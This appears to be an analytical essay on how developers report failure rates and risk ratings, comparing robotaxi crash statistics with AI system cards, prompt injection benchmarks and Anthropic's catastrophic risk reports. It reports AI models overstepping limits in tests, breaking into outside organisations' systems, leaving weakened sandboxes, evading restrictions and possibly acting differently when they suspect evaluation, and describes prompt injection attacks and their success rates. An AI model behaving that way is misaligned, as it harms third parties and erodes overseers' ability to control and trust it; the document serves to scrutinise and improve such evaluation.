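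These bounds don't tighten as the fleet grows. A company with ten times as many cars collects miles ten times as fast, but it still observes only 365 days a year, and a shared failure would strand ten times as many cars. A company can therefore have a very low crash rate per mile and still face a substantial chance of a day when many of its cars fail at once.

Smaller clusters of crashes also make the Poisson interval around the crash rate too narrow, because crashes within a cluster are not independent. For example, a faulty map might send several cars into the same closed road.

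### Showing uncertainty to readers

Waymo's charts include error bars, but the summary table on its page gives only single figures. A company could express the uncertainty in several ways:

| Form | Wording for Waymo's serious crashes |
| --- | --- |
| Range | "85% to 99% fewer" |
| Lower limit | "at least 85% fewer" |
| Count | "95% fewer, based on 3 crashes" |
| One more failure | "95% fewer, or 93% if there had been one more crash" |
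| Words | "about 95% fewer, with some uncertainty" |

The range gives the most information, but readers may wrongly think every value in it is equally likely. "At least 85%" is easier to remember and would probably still be true after the next crash. Experts could calculate the interval from the count, but few passengers could. Readers can understand the effect of one more crash without knowing statistics, but describing only that effect makes the uncertainty look too small, since the interval extends to almost nine crashes. The phrase "some uncertainty" gives readers no idea how large the uncertainty is.

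Companies may lose little trust by admitting uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, using facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of that fall came when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words rather than numbers, which is a good reason to prefer "85% to 99%" to "some uncertainty". However, people may react differently when a company is describing its own product.

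Admitting uncertainty may even protect trust when a forecast goes wrong. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to decide whether to pay to salt roads before a possible frost. Those who saw numerical uncertainty alongside the temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a single temperature. They were also more willing to act on the forecasts when these became less accurate. Robotaxi passengers don't get such regular feedback, but a fourth serious crash would be a similar test, because it would make "20x fewer" wrong while "85% to 99% fewer" would still hold.

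An interval can also make a figure look more certain than it is, because it accounts only for chance. Waymo's 183 or so injury crashes give a narrow interval, a reduction of about 79% to 85%. Removing the correction for unreported human crashes lowers the estimate to 74%, well below that interval. Waymo says it is hard to calculate an interval for the correction. A second figure without the correction would show readers how much the estimate depends on it.

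## Do failure rates in system cards describe risk in use?

Waymo's record has gaps, but it counts crashes on real roads. Companies that develop AI models mostly publish failure rates from tests. They report these in system cards, which they release with new models to describe tests, known failures and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is more than 190 pages long, and its failure rates have many denominators.

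| What Anthropic measured | Denominator | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping with malicious requests as a coding agent | 610 runs (61 prompts, 10 times each) | 11% |
| Carrying out malicious tasks on a computer | 112 tasks | 6% |
| Answering single harmful requests about elections | 300 prompts | 0% |
| Responding badly in longer conversations about elections | 120 conversations | 9% |
| Trying to get round restrictions during internal use | all monitored responses | under 0.01% |

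Waymo's record covers ordinary driving, most of which involves no danger. By contrast, every prompt behind the 11% asks for something Anthropic forbids, such as malware. The 11% is therefore the chance of failure given a malicious request, and it doesn't measure how often such requests arrive. Reading it as "Opus 5 helps criminals 11% of the time" applies it to the wrong set of requests.

The two election tests show how much the failure rate depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. Opus 5 declined every harmful request that came as a single message, but when simulated users built up to the harmful request over several messages, about 9% of conversations included an inappropriate response. Those 120 conversations came from only 12 scenarios, each run ten times, so they provide less evidence than 120 separate situations would.

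The last row comes closest to a rate per mile because it covers the model's actual work inside Anthropic. But it also covers some tests, and it includes only the attempts that Anthropic's monitoring caught.

### Comparing developers on prompt injection

AI agents read web pages, emails and files while working for a user. Hidden text in any of these can make an agent follow a stranger's instructions, a hazard called prompt injection. Developers measure a model's vulnerability to it with an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the model do what the attacker wants.

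Anthropic reports results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference did not favour Anthropic. It warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because Gemini was among the targets in the competition that produced the attacks.

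OpenAI reports how often its models resist attacks, not how often attacks succeed. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (鲍), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's system card of October 2026, gives scores of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, so attacks succeeded 2.87% and 4.20% of the time. Because the two companies used different attacks, these rates can't be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's 0.2%.

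Reporting resistance rather than failure also hides differences between models. On another OpenAI test, of whether a model gives priority to the right instructions, Sol scored 99.99% and Luna 99.79%, which means Luna failed 21 times as often.

A fair comparison between developers requires a shared test, and even then somebody has to choose the attacks and each model's configuration. One of the competitors published the results of the Gray Swan comparison.

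### Why one attempt doesn't predict a hundred

A persistent attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same chance of success *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The reported rates don't follow this formula. The figures for Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from the Opus 5 system card.

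| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

A reader who saw only the 4.7% would badly underestimate a persistent attacker. Scaling that rate up to 100 attempts would instead lead the reader to conclude that the attacker almost always succeeds.

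The attempts probably aren't independent, because some test cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 63% of the cases for Opus 4.5 were vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and that attacks on the other 37% never succeeded. The success rate would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within 10 and 63% within 100, which almost exactly matches the reported rates. In that case, the success rate would be no higher within 1,000 attempts than within 100. But attacks on the resistant cases might also succeed eventually, so we can't tell from the data what would happen beyond the number of attempts tested.

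Gray Swan's benchmark changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, so the table doesn't show how much Anthropic's models improved over that period. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested on the same version, and the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which followed in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test in it.

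### Settings and safeguards

Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who refine their attacks, in three settings: writing code, operating a computer through its screen, and using a web browser. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, first without and then with additional safeguards. All figures are for models using extended thinking, in which they reason at length before acting.

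| Setting | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 0.56%, then 0.18% | 0.31%, then 0.09% | 0.45%, then 0.41% |
| Computer use | 0.54%, then 0.25% | 2.25%, then 1.46% | 0.82%, then 0.46% |
| Browser | 3.70%, then 0% | 0.93%, then 0% | 29.7%, then 0% |

Without safeguards, prompt injection attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 66 times as often in the browser as in coding. The ranking of the three models also changed with the setting. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant in coding and in the browser, and Opus 5 was the most resistant in computer use. So a single "prompt injection rate" for a model would not describe anyone's use of it very well.

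The failure rate is much higher when counted by scenario than by attempt. In coding, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of those 8,000 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, which is the 0.56% in the table. These successes were spread over 13 scenarios, so the attacker succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios.

In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios. Attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in 2,600 attempts across the other 13. This is a small version of Koopman's risk hot spot, and a user whose work resembled the vulnerable scenario would face a much higher risk than the 0.54% average.

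Percentages can also look more precise than they are when they come from a small number of scenarios. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Rounded, 11 out of 14 is 78.6% and 8 out of 14 is 57.1%, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, the safeguards stopped the attacks in three more scenarios, which is much weaker evidence than the decimal places suggest.

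The figures without safeguards describe the model rather than the residual risk to its users, and even the figures with safeguards may not describe every user's risk. Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, which always checks incoming text for hidden instructions and has an optional "auto mode" that also blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the model with both protections and with neither, but not with the check alone. Someone who uses Cowork without auto mode can guess that their failure rate is between 0% and 3.7%, but the card doesn't include it.

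The Decoder soon reported the 0% under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Much of that result came from the safeguards, since attackers broke 11 of the 129 browser scenarios without them. With auto mode on, only one of 1,290 attempts had succeeded against Opus 4.8, so the new result was one success fewer. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what users do, the rule of three shows that no successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with about 2% of such scenarios being vulnerable.

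A safeguard can raise a failure rate while reducing risk. When Anthropic's classifiers stop Opus 5 from handling a request, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. This combination scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures of how well behaviour matched Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic still believes the combination is safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

### From a test rate to a rate in use

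To estimate how many attacks succeed in practice, a developer would need to know how often its agents meet one. In the simplest case:

successful attacks = tasks × share of tasks that meet an attack × attack success rate

A hypothetical service handles 10 million tasks a day, and 0.2% of attacks on it succeed. If 1 task in 100,000 involves an attack, one attack succeeds every five days. If 1 in 1,000 does, 20 attacks succeed every day. The published success rate would be the same in both cases, because system cards report how often attacks succeed but not how often they occur.

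Even this is too simple, because if a new attack succeeds, more people will use it, and both numbers will rise together. Anthropic points out that one hidden instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. Successful attacks could therefore arrive in clusters, like the failures of a robotaxi fleet that runs the same faulty software.

Failure rates can differ enormously between tests and use. During internal use, Anthropic's monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses, and Anthropic describes the rate for Mythos 5 as comparable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026)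 reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs (21%).

The two rates are compatible. A run in the institute's test could include a great many responses, and the task gave the model a reason and an opportunity to overstep, while most office work gives it neither. The rates also count different behaviour, and trying to get round a web filter is usually less serious than interfering with a stranger's computer. The 21% is a warning about what the model may do given a similar task and similar access. The rate of under 0.01% is more useful for estimating how often the model oversteps in a company like Anthropic, but it could rise quickly if staff used the model for more hacking tasks.

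Choosing a denominator is difficult even when the failures are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found the first three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

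Three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The larger search offers reassurance that Anthropic didn't overlook other incidents. Its total would be a poor denominator for a failure rate, though, because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly, and many of those transcripts came from settings where the model had no internet access and could not have failed this way. Anthropic doesn't present the figures as a rate, but a careless reader could easily mistake them for one.

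### Over a million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, over a million people, showed signs of suicidal planning in their conversations. The problem can sound marginal or like a public health emergency, depending on whether readers see the percentage or the count.

Both numbers measure how many people may need help, not how often ChatGPT responds badly, so neither is a failure rate. If ChatGPT mishandled 1% of those users' conversations, at least 10,000 people would receive a poor response each week. At 10%, at least 100,000 would. Either number could rise because ChatGPT had become more popular or more people in distress had found it helpful, and a better model wouldn't necessarily lower it.

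The estimate also depends on how accurately software recognises these conversations. If the software wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the other users, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.1%, two-thirds of the reported figure.

For the disclosure to describe residual risk, OpenAI would also have to report how often its model gives these users harmful or inadequate answers and, ideally, what happens to those users afterwards. Their outcomes are much harder to find out, since most people don't go back and tell a chatbot what happened to them.

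### Are the tests hard enough, and on the right things?

Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks are much stronger than a typical attack. They came from a competition, and the benchmark includes only those that worked well across several models, which raises the success rate. But the set is also fixed, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets "can provide a false sense of security" because a model may resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

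Tests with attackers who adapt partly solve this. Anthropic calls its version deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. In the coding test, however, the attacker had practised on earlier models before attacking Opus 5. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic had previously paid outsiders to attack its latest model at the time directly, but was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the card.

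It also matters whether a model has trained on similar attacks. According to 鲍's report, OpenAI used its automated attack system, GPT-Red, both in training its models to resist attacks and in the tests it reported. Training this way is a sensible way to make a model safer, but testing with the same system may make the model look more resistant than it is. Anthropic says it never trains its models on the 129 browser environments.

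Some tests become less useful because models get too good at them. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark after its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Such a test can still reveal that a new model is much worse, but it can't show which of two good models is safer. Replacing the test makes that comparison possible again, but readers can no longer compare new models with old ones.

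Models increasingly suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being watched, a test will understate how often it fails in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove that the model believed it was being tested or that it acted differently.

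Developers can't solve this by counting how often a model voices its suspicion. Opus 5 did so less often than several earlier Claude models, for reasons Anthropic doesn't understand. But when Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity, they found cases in which it seemed aware that it was being graded but didn't mention it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

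Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI notes that its GPT-6 models sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection attack, which makes the results harder to apply to ordinary use. In Anthropic's four security incidents, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. A model that treats a real system as part of an exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse, so test awareness could make a failure rate too high or too low.

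### What 3.1%, 3.3% and 39% predict

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a test of whether models stay within a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model's actions away from other systems. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and recorded how often each model used files or credentials from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates as 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

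The drop from 39% to 3.1% is a relative reduction of 92%, which is far too large to be due to chance unless the test was tiny. About 20 scenarios per model would usually be enough to detect it. The drop suggests that Mythos 5.2 is much less likely than Mythos 5 to cross a boundary when it has the opportunity. The high rate for Mythos 5 also fits its behaviour in the UK institute's hacking challenge, which is some evidence that the test measures a real tendency.

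The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is not a good reason to choose Mythos 5.2 over Opus 5.5. If those were the true rates, Anthropic would need roughly 120,000 scenarios for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

None of the three rates predicts how often a model will break out in use. The test counts only scenarios with a weakened sandbox, while a customer's sandbox may be stronger or absent. The rates don't measure severity either, because reading a stray file counts the same as using someone's password. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often said it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Part of its improvement over Mythos 5 could therefore come from being better at recognising tests.

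### The case for publishing the rates anyway

Developers can reasonably answer that tests are the only evidence available before release. Measuring the failure rate in use would mean waiting for people to get hurt, and many successful attacks would go undetected. Crash tests also help buyers and engineers compare designs, even though they don't predict how many people will die in a particular car next year.

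Test rates also help find faults that someone can fix. Mythos 5's 29.7% rate in the browser shows that it shouldn't browse the web unprotected, and the 0% rate with auto mode shows how to protect it. OpenAI also tested whether models obey restrictions. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a badly configured review system in 0.3% of scenarios and GPT-6 Sol never did. In another, at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Sol still got round restrictions 28% of the time, down from 34%. Publishing only the first result would have made GPT-6 Sol seem much more likely to obey restrictions.

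Publishing unflattering numbers also gives outsiders something to question. Anthropic's system card shows that Opus 5 was less resistant to attacks than the earlier Sonnet 5 in both coding and the browser. The card lists attempts, scenarios and safeguards separately, so readers can work out that one scenario accounts for every successful attack in computer use.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real work. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool. Starting from tasks that people gave the model should produce a more realistic mix of easy and risky situations than a list of prompts written to provoke misbehaviour. The forecast's accuracy still depends on OpenAI's staff using Codex roughly as customers do, and a simulation based on past traffic won't include attacks invented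 later.

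## Does a rating such as "very low" tell a reader enough?

AI developers get many failure rates from tests, but none for the outcomes they fear most, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or a model that sabotages research into AI safety. Every few months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses the catastrophic risks from its models and rates them in words, such as "very low".

Risk ratings use words mainly because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of this kind, so there are no failures to count. The lack of failures is also weak evidence of safety. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the rule of three, four years without a catastrophe give a 95% upper bound of about 0.75 catastrophes a year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but the reasons for thinking it is lower have to come from something other than the lack of catastrophes so far.

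A precise number could also make guesswork look like measurement. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote of the risk from automated research that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". Publishing a figure such as 0.1% would have hidden that disagreement, but a rating such as "very low" can hide it just as well.

### How people read probability words

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on the text, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what chance they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80% (Kent, *Words of Estimative Probability*, 1964).

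Readers of medicine leaflets often take words such as "rare" to mean a much larger risk than intended. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, told some heart patients that pancreatitis was a "rare" side effect of their drug, and told others that it affected 0.04% of people. The first group put the chance at 18% on average and the second at 2.1%. Both groups greatly overestimated the risk, but the group given the word did so by much more.

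The best-known research concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. Unlike Anthropic, the panel gives its words numerical definitions. "Very unlikely" means a probability below 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means one below 1%. Budescu, Por and colleagues showed sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, overestimating the unlikely events and underestimating the likely ones. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the panel's definitions and helped them tell the terms apart. An earlier study by Budescu and colleagues found that people's readings also varied with their beliefs about climate change.

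If AI ratings work the same way, many people will take a "very low" risk of catastrophe to mean a chance of several per cent, which would be alarming. Others, especially those who trust the company, may take it to mean practically zero. Copying the climate panel's scale would only partly help, because its lowest category covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in 200 million, and that difference matters a great deal for a global catastrophe.

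### Four ratings in ten months

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) contains Anthropic's first rating of the risk that its models' own misaligned actions lead to catastrophe. Anthropic had published three more ratings by August 2026.

| Date | Main models covered | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
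| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The ratings don't all cover the same risk. Anthropic's February rating included harm from innocent mistakes a model makes in high-stakes work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which gave the April rating, excluded "honest mistakes", and so did the August report. The April rating also covered "significantly harmful" outcomes rather than the "catastrophic" ones covered in February. The first change narrows the category and the second probably widens it, but a reader who compared only the ratings would miss both.

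The April rating also shows that risk can rise without a change in rating. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also riskier than its predecessors because it was more capable and worked more independently. The phrase "higher than for previous models" gives the direction of the change but not its size, so a reader can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

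In August the rating changed too, to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* gives a slightly different account, in which the main argument of Anthropic's report led to "very low", but Anthropic settled on "low" because it had become less certain.

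The two explanations fit together. The incidents were nowhere near a catastrophe, but Anthropic had missed them until it searched old transcripts, and much of its case for low risk assumes that it would notice a model misbehaving. Doubt about an argument can also raise the risk itself. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if Anthropic's argument is right and 1 in 100 if it's wrong. With a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 5,000. With a 10% chance, it is about 1 in 900:

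0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

So Anthropic had a good reason to raise the rating even if it had found no new route to catastrophe. But a reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the company has discovered a danger or lost confidence in its evidence. The climate panel avoids this problem by using separate scales for likelihood and confidence.

The models had also changed. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and both were much more capable than Opus 4.6, the model the February rating was based on.

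News coverage can also report a rating without conveying how serious the harm would be. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) said that this rating covered "smaller hazards" than biological weapons. But in February, Anthropic had described the potential impact as nearly as big as that of its other catastrophic threats. Readers who think the hazard is small have little reason to notice a low rating, though they might if they knew it referred to a global catastrophe.

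### From a word to a probability or a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, requires risk reports to assess residual risk, which it describes as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". But the policy's requirements for these reports don't include a scale that converts "low" or "very low" into a range of probabilities.

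Anthropic doesn't always distinguish "very low" from "low". In its February report, it rated the risk from three of four threats "very low" and the risk from the fourth, new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, "low" with substantial uncertainty. It then summarised all four as "low". It also described the risk from automated research as both "very low" and "low" within a few pages. An article carried by Webull reports that Anthropic rated this risk "low" in August, with less confidence than before, but a reader of the February report can't be sure whether the rating has increased.

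The February report also used "very low" for both the risk that Anthropic's own systems add and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. With several developers, the total should be several times the risk from Anthropic alone, so the category must be wide enough to include both.

The February report comes closest to defining its ratings in two examples. Anthropic would consider catastrophic sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did. It would consider sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. The April update kept the second example but changed "highly plausible" to "higher". The examples show what affects the rating, but they don't attach probabilities to the terms.

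In August, Anthropic wrote a formula for the main risk. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic divided the risk into several types of misalignment and, for each type, multiplied the probability that it occurs by the expected harm and by the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic then argued for each factor in words. For example, it called severe misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour without anyone knowing "very unlikely", and the resulting harm "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

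Two readers could accept both claims and reach very different estimates of the risk. If one takes the claims to mean 5% and 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and does its harm is 5% × 40%, or 2%. If the other takes them to mean 0.1% and 80%, the chance is 0.1% × 20%, or 0.02%. The estimates differ by a factor of 100 only because the two readers interpret the words differently.

The ratings aren't much better for deciding whether benefits justify a risk. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, roughly the toll of COVID-19, a 1 in 100 chance of it amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, and a 1 in a million chance amounts to 10. Both chances could be called "very low", but benefits that justify the smaller risk might not justify the larger one.

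The section on risk reports in Anthropic's policy attaches no consequence to a move from "very low" to "low". The rating that matters there is "high". If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because other developers pose similar risks anyway, it must publish further analysis of its competitors and of the benefits. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The public learned from the change in August that Anthropic was more worried than before. That is useful information that a company has little commercial reason to disclose, but a regulator can't tell from it what to do.

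### Correct but not supported

In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the February report's section on automated research. That section covers the risk that AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the global balance of power or that people lose control of AI. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because it judged that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the work of Anthropic's researchers.

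In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Most of the company's tests had become too easy to be informative. On one of them, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613; Anthropic would have taken a score below 0.6 as ruling out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

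The survey asked whether, with modest improvements to the tools around it, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought there was a 45% chance would have given the same answer as 16 who thought there was no chance.

Five of the 16 participants initially chose an answer higher than "less than 50%". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a "no". The accurate result was 15 answers of "less than 50%" and one unknown.

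METR also criticised the survey's wording. Staff read in the introduction that their answers would help rule the dangerous level of capability in or out, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could have biased the results towards lower risk, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Because of its own earlier research, METR doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

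The argument for low risk had two gaps that better survey answers would not have filled. First, AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR was therefore uncertain whether showing that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research was enough to call the risk low. Second, Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields without arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first.

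METR agreed with the rating because of evidence outside the original report. Its own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. If METR had relied only on the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

A rating can be correct by luck even when the evidence doesn't support it. This matters most for the next model, because a company has to decide whether to release it before the public has used it for months without incident. A survey that can't distinguish 1% from 49% will be no better at detecting danger if that model is dangerous.

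The reasons given for a rating also need to be true. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", partly because software filters were supposed to stop its more capable models from helping people make them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters were missing from millions of conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The risk may still have been very low, since few contractors are likely to want a biological weapon, but the rating relied partly on a safeguard that was not fully in place.

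### What "High" means at OpenAI

OpenAI and Google have mostly graded what a model can do rather than its residual risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls a model's capability "High" if the model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could create entirely new ones. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) instead sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

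OpenAI's "High" capability label describes a model's danger before safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" rating describes the risk that remains after them, so a model with the first label isn't necessarily riskier than one with the second. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

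In its framework, OpenAI judges the remaining risk by whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it, while Google judges it by whether it has reached an acceptable level. Neither phrase corresponds to a probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is more precise than Anthropic's description of catastrophic risk, which mentions existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Readers need to know both how bad the harm would be, which OpenAI makes clearer, and how likely the developer thinks it is, which Anthropic states more explicitly.

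### Numbers, reasons and conditions

One argument for numerical estimates is that they expose disagreements, as they did when Kent questioned his colleagues. Regulators can compare a number with a limit, and analysts can put it into a formula like Anthropic's. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe against a long record, but people can check forecasts of the steps that lead to it. If staff had given percentages in the survey, Anthropic could have found out three months later how good their judgement was.

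Anthropic does use numbers for capabilities. Its policy counts AI research as automated if, for example, models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost. The policy also sets a threshold at AI doubling the rate of progress expected without its help. Whether a model meets these thresholds is also difficult to measure, but outsiders can at least use the numbers to argue about it.

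The best argument against giving a number is that people may mistake an expert estimate for a measurement like Waymo's crash rate. A fall from 0.2% to 0.1% would look like progress even if the company had only asked different experts. An honest range might also run from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, which could justify almost any decision. But a reader would be better off knowing that the experts were so uncertain than seeing "very low" and assuming that they agreed. A company might also choose a flattering number, though it has the same incentive to choose a flattering word, which is harder to prove wrong.

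Research on the climate panel suggests printing a numerical range next to the word. A developer could write that the risk over the next year is "very low (our experts' estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500)". This gives the period, shows how much the experts disagree and makes clear that the figures are judgements. METR suggested a similar format for the staff survey, with "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" as the lowest option, which it considered closer to "very low". That figure would describe the chance that the model can replace a researcher. The chance of a catastrophe should be lower still, because several other things would also have to go wrong.

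When experts can't agree even on a range, a company can still give the reasons for its rating. In February, Anthropic described eight ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe and graded each reason for doubting them as strong, moderate or weak. These grades are also words, but a critic can use them to see where the argument is weakest. METR could find the faults in the survey only because Anthropic had disclosed that it relied on it.

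A company can also say in advance what would change its rating. The April update has a section on observations that could change the assessment, but it doesn't name any that would move the rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic says only that many findings could make parts of the analysis inapplicable, and that it would probably redo the work for new training runs. A specific condition would be more useful, such as "We will raise the rating if a model breaks into an outside system and we take more than a week to notice." Readers could then have checked the August decision against a rule that Anthropic wrote before the incidents came to light.

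thezvi doubts that companies would stick to such rules. He expects a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold, and one whose model is obviously dangerous to act even if the model hasn't crossed it. Rules that a company can rewrite provide weaker protection than a limit set by a regulator. Still, outsiders can see when a company changes a published condition and ask it to explain why, which they can't do if the standard for "low" exists only in the minds of the people who chose the word.

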